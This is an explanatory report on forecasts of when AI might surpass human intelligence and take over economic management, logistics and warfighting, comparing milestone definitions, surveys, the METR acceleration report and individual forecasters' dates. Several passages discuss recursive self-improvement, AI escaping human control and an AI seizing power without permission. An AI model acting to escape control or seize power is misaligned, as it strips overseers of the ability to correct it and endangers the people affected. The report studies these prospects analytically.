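# When AI might surpass human intelligence and take over economic management, logistics and warfighting

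## What the forecasts claim

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. No such system exists. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass any person at every intellectual activity, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Forecasters try to estimate when AI will reach that level or a milestone on the way to it. Whether such systems would then run companies, supply chains and wars is a separate question.

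By November 2026, some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year, according to John Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) on the military news site Defense One. They saw AI speeding up research and potentially creating a runaway loop.

Much of that month's alarm followed a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They estimated that the models' test scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and they attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. Humans still directed the work, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence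 METR had found most informative, as disclosed in the opening notice of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Later in November OpenAI published richer data on its own models and found only a small speedup on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### The vocabulary of the forecasts

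An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using software tools. For example, an agent asked to fix a fault in a program opens the code, edits it, runs the tests, and edits again until the tests pass or it runs out of time, whereas a chatbot asked about the fault returns an explanation.

Developers compare such systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. METR's benchmark consists of software tasks, whose difficulty it grades by how long a human expert would need for each. The results give an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert working time, that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, an agent with a five-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take an expert five hours, regardless of how long the agent itself works.

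In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) revisits her January 2026 forecast of the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored around 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too cautious. That score was uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The best models were by then solving nearly everything in the test, which researchers call saturation, and a saturated test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

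A forecaster's median is the date by which they give the event a 50% chance. For a group, the word usually means the middle answer, with half the members naming an earlier date and half a later one. The median can differ from the most likely year. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and they later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year while their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to arrival before 2027, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%.

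Many of the short forecasts also hold only if a stated condition is met. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is the latest revision from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and was published five days after the METR report. It forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The update defines this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones.

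The condition matters because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had backed him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by some date without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% plus 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Quoting the 60% without the condition would wrongly suggest that the milestone is more likely than not to arrive by that date.

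### Three fields and three levels of takeover

Economic management means deciding how a firm or a whole economy uses its money, people and materials. A typical task is dividing next year's investment budget between two factories. Logistics means getting goods to the right place in time, for instance by choosing which trucks carry which pallets inland after a storm closes the main road from a port. Warfighting means planning and running military operations. It includes battle management, which is matching forces, weapons and targets during an operation, such as deciding which interceptor to fire at which incoming drone.

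AI can take over such work to different degrees. Take a supermarket that has to reorder milk. At the lowest level, AI advises a human. It predicts that the milk will run out on Thursday and suggests ordering 400 cartons, and the manager decides and places the order. At the next level, AI acts with human approval. It fills in the order on the supplier's website and sends it once the manager confirms. At the highest level, AI decides what to order and places the order itself, and the manager learns of it when the milk is delivered.

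A system's level of autonomy has little to do with how capable it is. A simple rule that orders 400 cartons whenever fewer than 100 remain has almost no intelligence, yet it operates at the highest level. A system that outperforms every buyer in the grocery trade may remain an adviser for years because its owner prefers that. AI could therefore surpass people and take over from them at different times, so each event needs its own forecast.

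### The argument in four steps

The case for an early takeover of all three fields needs four things to happen:

1. Measured progress continues at something like its recent pace.
2. AI speeds up AI research, and the better systems that result speed it up further, until AI outdoes top human experts at cognitive work.
3. That ability carries over to economic management, logistics and warfighting as people actually practice them.
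4. Institutions hand the tasks over and let AI decide and act alone.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) divides much the same outlook into three claims: AI will soon improve itself, superintelligence will quickly follow, and the world will then change radically in a short time. He points out that each claim combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. So a person can agree that things are heading through every step above and still reject the 2027 date.

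Continued progress is the best-documented of the four, though people dispute what the measurements track. Recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power, as Mother Jones noted, and those increases may not last. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts the benchmarks themselves. Benchmark designers need tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, which favors clear-cut problems over the messy ones common in everyday work. He argues that in OpenAI's own data on real research tasks, the length of task its agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, benchmark scores can keep rising for some time without an equal gain in useful work.

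The runaway loop begins at the research step, with recursive self-improvement, in which one version of a model builds a better version, which builds a better one again. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives a reason to expect limits on the loop's speed, at least early on. Building a model takes many kinds of specialist, and AI does not help all of them equally. An agent may write all the code long before it can negotiate for a collection of undigitized scientific papers. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless expect the loop to run fast. They give a 35–65% chance that what they call top-expert-dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028.

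In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that the METR report concerns the automation of AI research, and so has no bearing on whether an AI that excels at research will soon excel at everything else. People who expect a long wait between the two usually think that outside factors, such as the need to collect data in other fields, will slow progress. The step from research to other fields seems to me the right one to question, as economic management, logistics and warfighting show.

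A research team can train a small model and score it within days, but a firm that splits its budget between two factories may wait years to learn whether it chose well, and a general staff may never get to test its war plan. According to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner thinks superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. He also calls current systems' abilities "spiky", meaning they are superhuman in parts of mathematics but still below human level in some matters of common sense.

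Institutions can refuse to hand these tasks over to AI. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving" and that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Even institutions willing to hand the tasks over may take a long time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, separates technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. It cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labor was 2116. That gap of 69 years is too large to be explained by the wording of the questions, which shifts answers to such surveys by ten to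 15 years.

### Which step the dates refer to

The best-known forecasts with short timelines date only the research step. Its milestones include the automated coder, the superhuman AI researcher and top-expert-dominating AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the automated coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. All three milestones could be reached without any bank, port or army changing how it makes decisions.

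Headlines often skip to the question of who is in charge. The Hindustan Times headline is about whether AI will soon escape human control, but the article is largely about whether a model could build its own successor. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), lists several events that people have in mind when they talk about AI timelines, including a system with particular capabilities, an impact on the physical world, the moment when humans drop out of AI research, and a visible takeover with AI clearly in charge. These events could be years apart.

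The word "takeover" adds to the confusion because it can also mean an AI system seizing power without permission. Forecasts of that event leave out the handover step, in which people give an AI system permission that they can later withdraw, as when a supermarket lets an agent buy its milk. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, warned in November of a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster could kill very large numbers of people or a government could be overthrown. Mother Jones called that timeline an outlier even among people who worry about such risks.

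### Why the steps do not simply multiply

Someone can be confident in each of the four steps and still find the whole argument somewhat less likely than not. With an illustrative 80% chance for each step, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

That calculation is correct only if each 80% is the chance of a step given that all the earlier ones have happened. In symbols, with the upright bar read as "given":

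P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

People more often judge each step separately. If they give each of four steps an 80% chance, the chance that all four succeed could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. It is 80% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and 20% if no two ever fail together, because the four 20% chances of failure then add up to 80%.

The chance that all four steps happen is higher if they share a cause. Suppose there is a 70% chance that current training methods work for almost any skill, and that each step has a 95% chance of happening if they do and a 45% chance if they don't. Each step alone still has an 80% chance, but the chance of all four rises to about 58%, because success at one step is evidence that the methods work generally, which makes the other steps more likely.

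Progress on one step can speed up or delay others. Turner expects AI systems to get better at strategic thinking if people give them tasks like running a company, so handing over such tasks early would help AI ability carry over to them. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause because they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If governments or companies followed that advice, success at the research step would delay every later step.

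The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. Splitting the same scenario into ten steps at 80% each lowers the product to 11%. The product also covers only one route. Organizations can hand tasks to machines before any AI beats the best human experts. A retailer may let a simple program reorder its stock because the program is cheap, and a navy may let a machine fire at incoming missiles because no sailor reacts fast enough.

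## What counts as surpassing human intelligence

Forecasts of when AI will surpass human intelligence often give dates for different events. In October 2026 the website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had written papers on AI, and 22.3% of them said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). AGI broadly means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work, and Cybernews defined it as AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. Months earlier, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert had expected AGI in 2050, provided it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every desk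 job. The Cybernews sample was small and the two groups differ, but the definitions explain at least some of the gap between their answers.

### High-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labor

AI Impacts, a research group, has polled authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. Its main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asks respondents to ignore anything for which simply being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. It also asks them to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to judge whether the machines are feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts them.

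The same survey also asked about the full automation of labor. It defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and labor as fully automatable when this is true of every occupation. The instructions about juries and feasibility were the same. Neither definition specifies whether "human workers" means average workers or the best ones.

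Other surveys use HLMI for easier targets. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled AI researchers in 2012 and 2013. Their questionnaire, included in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), defines HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses HLMI to mean "human-level machine intelligence". Machines reach that level when they can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. An AI that matched the typical worker in 60% of professions would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but not the other two.

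### The LEAP panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). Its spring 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Some accounts wrongly say that the system has to outperform professionals in only 90% of occupations.

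A footnote on the institute's page gives a looser version, in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version uses the best humans as the benchmark instead of the 90th percentile and has no cost limit.

The survey lets the panelists decide whether AGI has arrived, asking how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. An earlier LEAP question shows how readers can misinterpret such forecasts. It asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress. A forecaster who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose the fastest scenario would answer 30%, although she sees no chance of a majority choosing it, and a reader may mistake her answer for a 30% chance that the scenario comes true. According to a comment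 under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics pointed out the problem. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) also objected that even the slowest scenario described AGI or something close to it.

Metaculus, a website that collects and scores public forecasts, avoids panels by listing tests. Its question on "weakly general AI" requires one system that can do four things:

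- pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with a human and a machine and try to tell them apart, at the standard of the former Loebner Prize's silver award
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

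The question on the "first general AI system" requires a system to pass a harder Turing test, which lasts two hours and includes images and audio. The system also has to average 90% on a large set of academic questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try. With suitable robot hardware, it has to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting platforms have to narrow their targets this way to make them checkable, and that narrower targets probably make their forecasts earlier than those from surveys.

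### From the automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project defines the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher by whether an AI company would rather give up its human staff or its AI. These definitions don't need separate limits for price, speed and reliability, because a company weighs all three when it chooses. An AI can meet them even if the company would much prefer to keep both.

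Top-expert-dominating AI has a broader scope, covering virtually all cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues note that these include adapting to new situations and learning new skills. A system that knew every procedure in a bank but could not learn a new one would not qualify.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, but he did not specify how much "greatly" is. He allowed for several forms, including a mind that thinks like a human but far faster, and a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organization. A data center full of AI workers could therefore qualify even if none of them was smarter than the best human.

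President Trump uses the phrase much more loosely. In September 2026 he relabeled artificial intelligence in general as "super intelligence". *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) contrasts this usage with the original meaning. American officials who use the term may therefore mean any AI, including an ordinary chatbot.

### The definitions side by side

| Milestone | Human comparator | Scope | Cost limit | Who decides that it has happened |
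|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts | Human workers, level unstated | Every task, including physical ones | Cheaper than humans | Nobody named |
| Full automation of labor, AI Impacts | Human workers, level unstated | Every occupation, including physical ones | Cheaper than humans | Nobody named |
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Typical human | Most professions | None | Nobody named |
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | Set scores on human tests | Four tests, none physical | None | A demonstration or a credible statement by the developers; a vote settles disputes |
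| First general AI system, Metaculus | Set scores on human tests | Four tests, one of them physical | None | As for weakly general AI |
| AGI, LEAP | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | Five times human labor | A majority of the panel |
| Automated coder, AI Futures | A company's whole engineering staff | Software engineering | Implied by the company's choice | A company's hypothetical choice |
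| Superhuman AI researcher, AI Futures | The best human researchers as a group | AI research | Implied by the company's choice | A company's hypothetical choice |
| Top-expert-dominating AI, AI Futures | Top expert in each field | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None | Nobody named |
| Superintelligence, Bostrom | Humans, by a wide margin | Virtually all cognitive domains | None | Nobody named |

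Forecasts of when AI will surpass humans depend on which year's humans it is compared with, because people use AI too. An accountant with an AI assistant may do far more in 2030 than in 2025. LEAP compares machines with the accountant of 2025, so its standard is fixed. The definition of HLMI has no base year, so a respondent who pictures the accountant of 2030 will expect the milestone later than one who pictures the accountant of 2025.

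Definitions cannot explain every difference between forecasts. In most respects HLMI is harder to reach than LEAP's AGI, since it includes physical work, does not let machines fail a tenth of tasks, and requires them to be cheaper than people. Yet the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey dated HLMI to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The LEAP experts dated AGI eight years later. LEAP's requirements that AGI be commercially available and that a majority agree it has arrived may add some delay, but the two groups probably also expect different rates of progress. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training and the same data often disagree even when they share a definition.

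### Why tasks and occupations came out 69 years apart

The 2023 AI Impacts survey dated HLMI to 2047 and full automation to 2116, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. Different participants answered the two questions, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so few if any of them contradicted themselves. The gap also predates the current wave of AI. Researchers in 2016 already put full automation 122 years away, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In the fourth survey, from December 2024, the dates were 2042 and 2098, and Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey still could not explain the gap.

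The averaging method can turn a modest difference of opinion into a large difference in dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve through three points from each participant, such as a 10% chance within 15 years. They then averaged the curves and reported the year the average reached 50%. Suppose 55% of respondents are certain that a milestone will arrive by 2060 and the other 45% are certain that it won't arrive before 2200. The average passes 50% by 2060. If the first group's share falls to 45%, the average doesn't reach 50% until after 2200. In the actual survey, the dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation.

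Grace and colleagues suggest several reasons why people might be more doubtful about occupations:

- Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue undisrupted.
- Before the question about full automation, participants had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking about real jobs may have made them more cautious.
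- Some may have thought of an occupation as more than its tasks, or as involving more physical work.
- Others may have dated the adoption of the machines, although the question told them to think of feasibility.

Physical work looks like a weak explanation. The same survey asked about 39 specific tasks, and participants gave AI a 50% chance of being able to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years. The longest forecast for any task was 27 years, for solving a famous open problem in mathematics. When participants named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics, followed by science, healthcare and management, which include few manual trades.

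It is more plausible that respondents confused feasibility with adoption, because specialists make the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If respondents read it that way, the 69-year gap would show how long they expect institutions to take to adopt capable AI. But the question was about feasibility, so the gap is evidence of slow adoption only to the extent that respondents ignored the instructions. The 10 to 15 years that Sarma and colleagues attribute to wording come from asking about one definition in different ways, and changing the definition itself could have a larger effect.

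Forecasts depend on how the question is asked, even when the definition of HLMI stays the same. Half of the participants named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The others gave the chance of HLMI arriving within set periods, in the style of the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, which asked about the next 10, 20 and 50 years. Their answers implied a wait of 34 years. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weighted both equally.

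### Three hard cases

Actual and imagined systems show where the definitions differ. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports two scores for the model on the foundation's test, ARC-AGI-3. The test is a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Humans can solve all of the puzzles. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the state of the puzzle and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that included features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in view as it plays.

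LEAP's definition concerns a commercially available system, so the higher score would count if customers can buy the model with those features, but the standard harness is fairer for comparing models. The foundation said that it was not claiming Astra is AGI. Neither score would settle the matter under LEAP's definition, because solving puzzles that ordinary people can solve is little evidence that a system outperforms the top tenth of auditors. If a question like those on Metaculus included 90% on ARC-AGI-3 among its required tests, Astra would pass or fail that test depending on which harness was used.

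An AI might plan better than any general but gradually lose track of its orders, so that it could not be left alone for a month. It could still be AGI by LEAP's definition if keeping a campaign on course is among the tenth of tasks it is allowed to fail in each occupation. It would not be HLMI, which requires success at every task, and probably not top-expert-dominating AI, since experts keep adapting to new situations for months. An army could use it as an adviser but would be unwise to let it decide and act alone.

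Poor long-term memory is one such weakness. Sarma and colleagues describe a test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57% overall, with a critical deficit in long-term memory. A long time horizon would not prove that newer systems have overcome this weakness, because an agent may finish a month of expert work in an afternoon and never need to remember anything for a month.

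Finally, an AI might plan supply perfectly while people still load and drive the trucks. This system could meet LEAP's definition, and even Bostrom's, because both concern cognitive work. It would not count as HLMI or as full automation of labor until robots could do the loading and driving. A robot could satisfy the physical part of the Metaculus question by assembling a model car, even if it could not unload a ship.

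An AI could manage logistics without robots. Human dispatchers direct drivers without driving the trucks themselves, and an AI with full authority over routes and stocks could do the same. The date of full automation is therefore a poor guide to when machines will take over supply decisions, which could happen much earlier.

### When the differences stop mattering

People who expect very fast progress have a reasonable reply to all this. If AI goes from automated coder to superintelligence within a year, a forecaster who gets the definition wrong will be off by only a few months. Suppose that AI can do tasks of a certain length, that a later milestone requires tasks 16 times as long, and that the length doubles at a steady rate. The later milestone is then four doublings away. In general, if the later milestone requires tasks k times as long:

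time between milestones = doubling time × log₂(k)

The wait is 16 months if each doubling takes four months, and four years if each takes a year. If AI speeds up its own development, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the milestones come closer together.

The reply works for milestones that differ only in how much of the same ability they require, such as the superhuman AI researcher and top-expert-dominating AI. Even then, it works only if that ability carries over from AI research to other fields. It fails when a milestone also requires something else. An AI that becomes ten times better at planning still has to wait for someone to build the robots. A system that costs 20 times as much as a human professional will not meet LEAP's definition until its price falls, however capable it is, and a panel may take years to agree that the milestone has been reached.

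Most AI researchers doubt that progress would be very fast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports median estimates of a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

Even forecasters who expect AGI fairly soon may expect a long delay between when AI can do a job and when it is used to do it. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. The post gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within three years of AGI's arrival, and a 50% chance within ten.

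## Who expects it, and when

Forecasts made in 2026 put the arrival of human-level or superhuman AI anywhere from the end of that year to the second half of the century. The earliest came from Elon Musk, founder of the AI developer xAI, who said in January that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026 if xAI could expand its infrastructure fast enough, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years*. TechBullion gives the wrong year for the 2023 AI Impacts result, so its figures for company leaders, several of which appear below, may also be wrong.

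Most of the newest forecasts give early dates. Inc. Russia reports that in late November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI researcher, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 65%. Paul Christiano expects AI to start improving much faster within a year or two. He gave three public lectures that month, which appear in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. A month earlier, Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", according to Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

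*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives median forecasts from Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They forecast when the American economy will grow by more than 5% a year, presumably because AGI has come into wide use.

| Who | When they said it | What they expect | Date given | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | AGI | End of 2026 | xAI expands its infrastructure |
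| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Presumably the same |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027; something close to it probable by the end of 2028 | For the 2028 date, no slowdown |
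| Nathan Benaich, Air Street Capital | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | AGI | Within a few years, possibly by 2027 | None reported |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks | Within 12 to 18 months | None reported |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Much faster AI progress | Within a year or two | None reported |
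| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028 | None reported |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | By April 2025 | AGI | Within five years | None reported |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Early 2026 | AGI | About 50% by 2030 | None reported |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | None |
| Scott Alexander | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None |
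| Andrej Karpathy, formerly OpenAI | Reported in early 2026 | AGI | About ten years away | None reported |
| Matthew Barnett, Epoch AI | About 2025 | US growth above 5% a year | 2035–2040 | None |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, as judged by most of the panel | 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
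| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, as judged by most of the panel | 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) | It happens before 2100 |
| Ege Erdil, Epoch AI | About 2025 | US growth above 5% a year | 2055–2060 | None |

Altman's entry comes from *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote *AI 2027*, but his own median forecast is 2034.

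Karpathy, one of the skeptics, argues that today's designs for AI agents are far from general capability. Even so, his estimate of ten years, counted from early 2026, gives 2036, well before the LEAP experts' median.

### Company leaders and other individuals

Most of the forecasts with early dates are one person's judgment. A company leader may have seen models that the public has not, and can revise a date as soon as the evidence changes. But outsiders usually can't inspect the reasoning behind the forecast, and the leader may benefit from an early date because it can attract investors and staff. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that some of the grandest claims come "with at least one eye on marketing".

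Commercial interest does not bias every forecast in the same direction. Hassabis, Musk and Amodei all sell AI, but Hassabis gives a later date than the other two. Christiano, despite his seat on OpenAI's board, says that the industry should probably slow down now. Company leaders' forecasting record is mixed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists failed predictions by Musk, Amodei and Altman, whereas Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that such leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months.

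Benaich's "AGI 2027" forecast has a different problem, which is that he did not define AGI. He has published predictions for the coming 12 months every autumn since 2018, and he grades them himself a year later. Of the ten he made in 2025, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. When a prediction has several parts, he grades it on all of them, but Lee points out that this rule can't help when AGI is undefined. Readers then supply their own definitions. For example, etnet's *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」* tells its Hong Kong audience that the predicted AGI will exceed the broad level of human intelligence.

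Many of the most alarmed forecasters work for nonprofits and have no product to sell, but they have ties to one another and to AI companies. Mother Jones describes them as a small world. Ajeya Cotra of METR is married to Christiano, and one co-author of METR's report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR takes no money from AI companies and now requires staff in that position to step back from the work.

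They also rely on much of the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues call the METR report the biggest influence on their November forecast, and it set off many of that month's other revisions. If the report is wrong, it has misled all of these forecasters at once, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. thezvi complains that they should have moved their dates months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the pace of their own work.

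### Forecasts from models

A forecaster can replace part of this judgment with arithmetic. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a very simple version that uses revenue. The leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and the figure was growing 4.1-fold annually. Six more years of such growth gives:

$20 billion × 4.1⁶ ≈ $95 trillion

That is close to the current output of the world economy, and it would arrive around the end of 2031. The group gives this method some weight but notes that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI.

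For its main model, the group estimated how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) an automated coder would require. The model then predicts when developers will have that much. To estimate the requirement, the group first had to decide what time horizon an automated coder would have. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that the answer is unclear, and that perhaps no finite time horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

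A single judgment of this kind can move the result by months. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder needed, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also estimated that time horizons were doubling every four months. If that rate holds, the lower requirement brings the date forward by:

4 months × log₂(3) ≈ 6 months

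Kokotajlo and colleagues report that his median forecast moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the shift came from new data and his shorter estimate of the doubling time.

Models can also miss a change that is about to happen. In August 2026 the group reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. Less than three months later, METR's findings implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had put the chance of such a large speedup below 4%. The forecasters then tried several methods, which gave dates for a superhuman AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. They warned that they had worked quickly and might have made errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

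### Panels and surveys

Surveys reduce the influence of any one person's judgment or interests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes LEAP, which surveys the same panel every month. A change in the answers is therefore more likely to mean that people have changed their minds than it would if each survey had new participants. LEAP also includes many questions that are easier to check than the one about AGI, such as when self-driving cars will make up 20% of American ride-hailing trips.

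The panel's median comes with a lot of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Relying only on the panel's best-informed member would therefore still leave a wide range of dates. Even so, the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

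The main weakness of surveys is that they go out of date. LEAP collected its AGI forecasts between April 20 and May 11, 2026, about six months before the METR report. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024. Forecasts can change quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for the full automation of labor.

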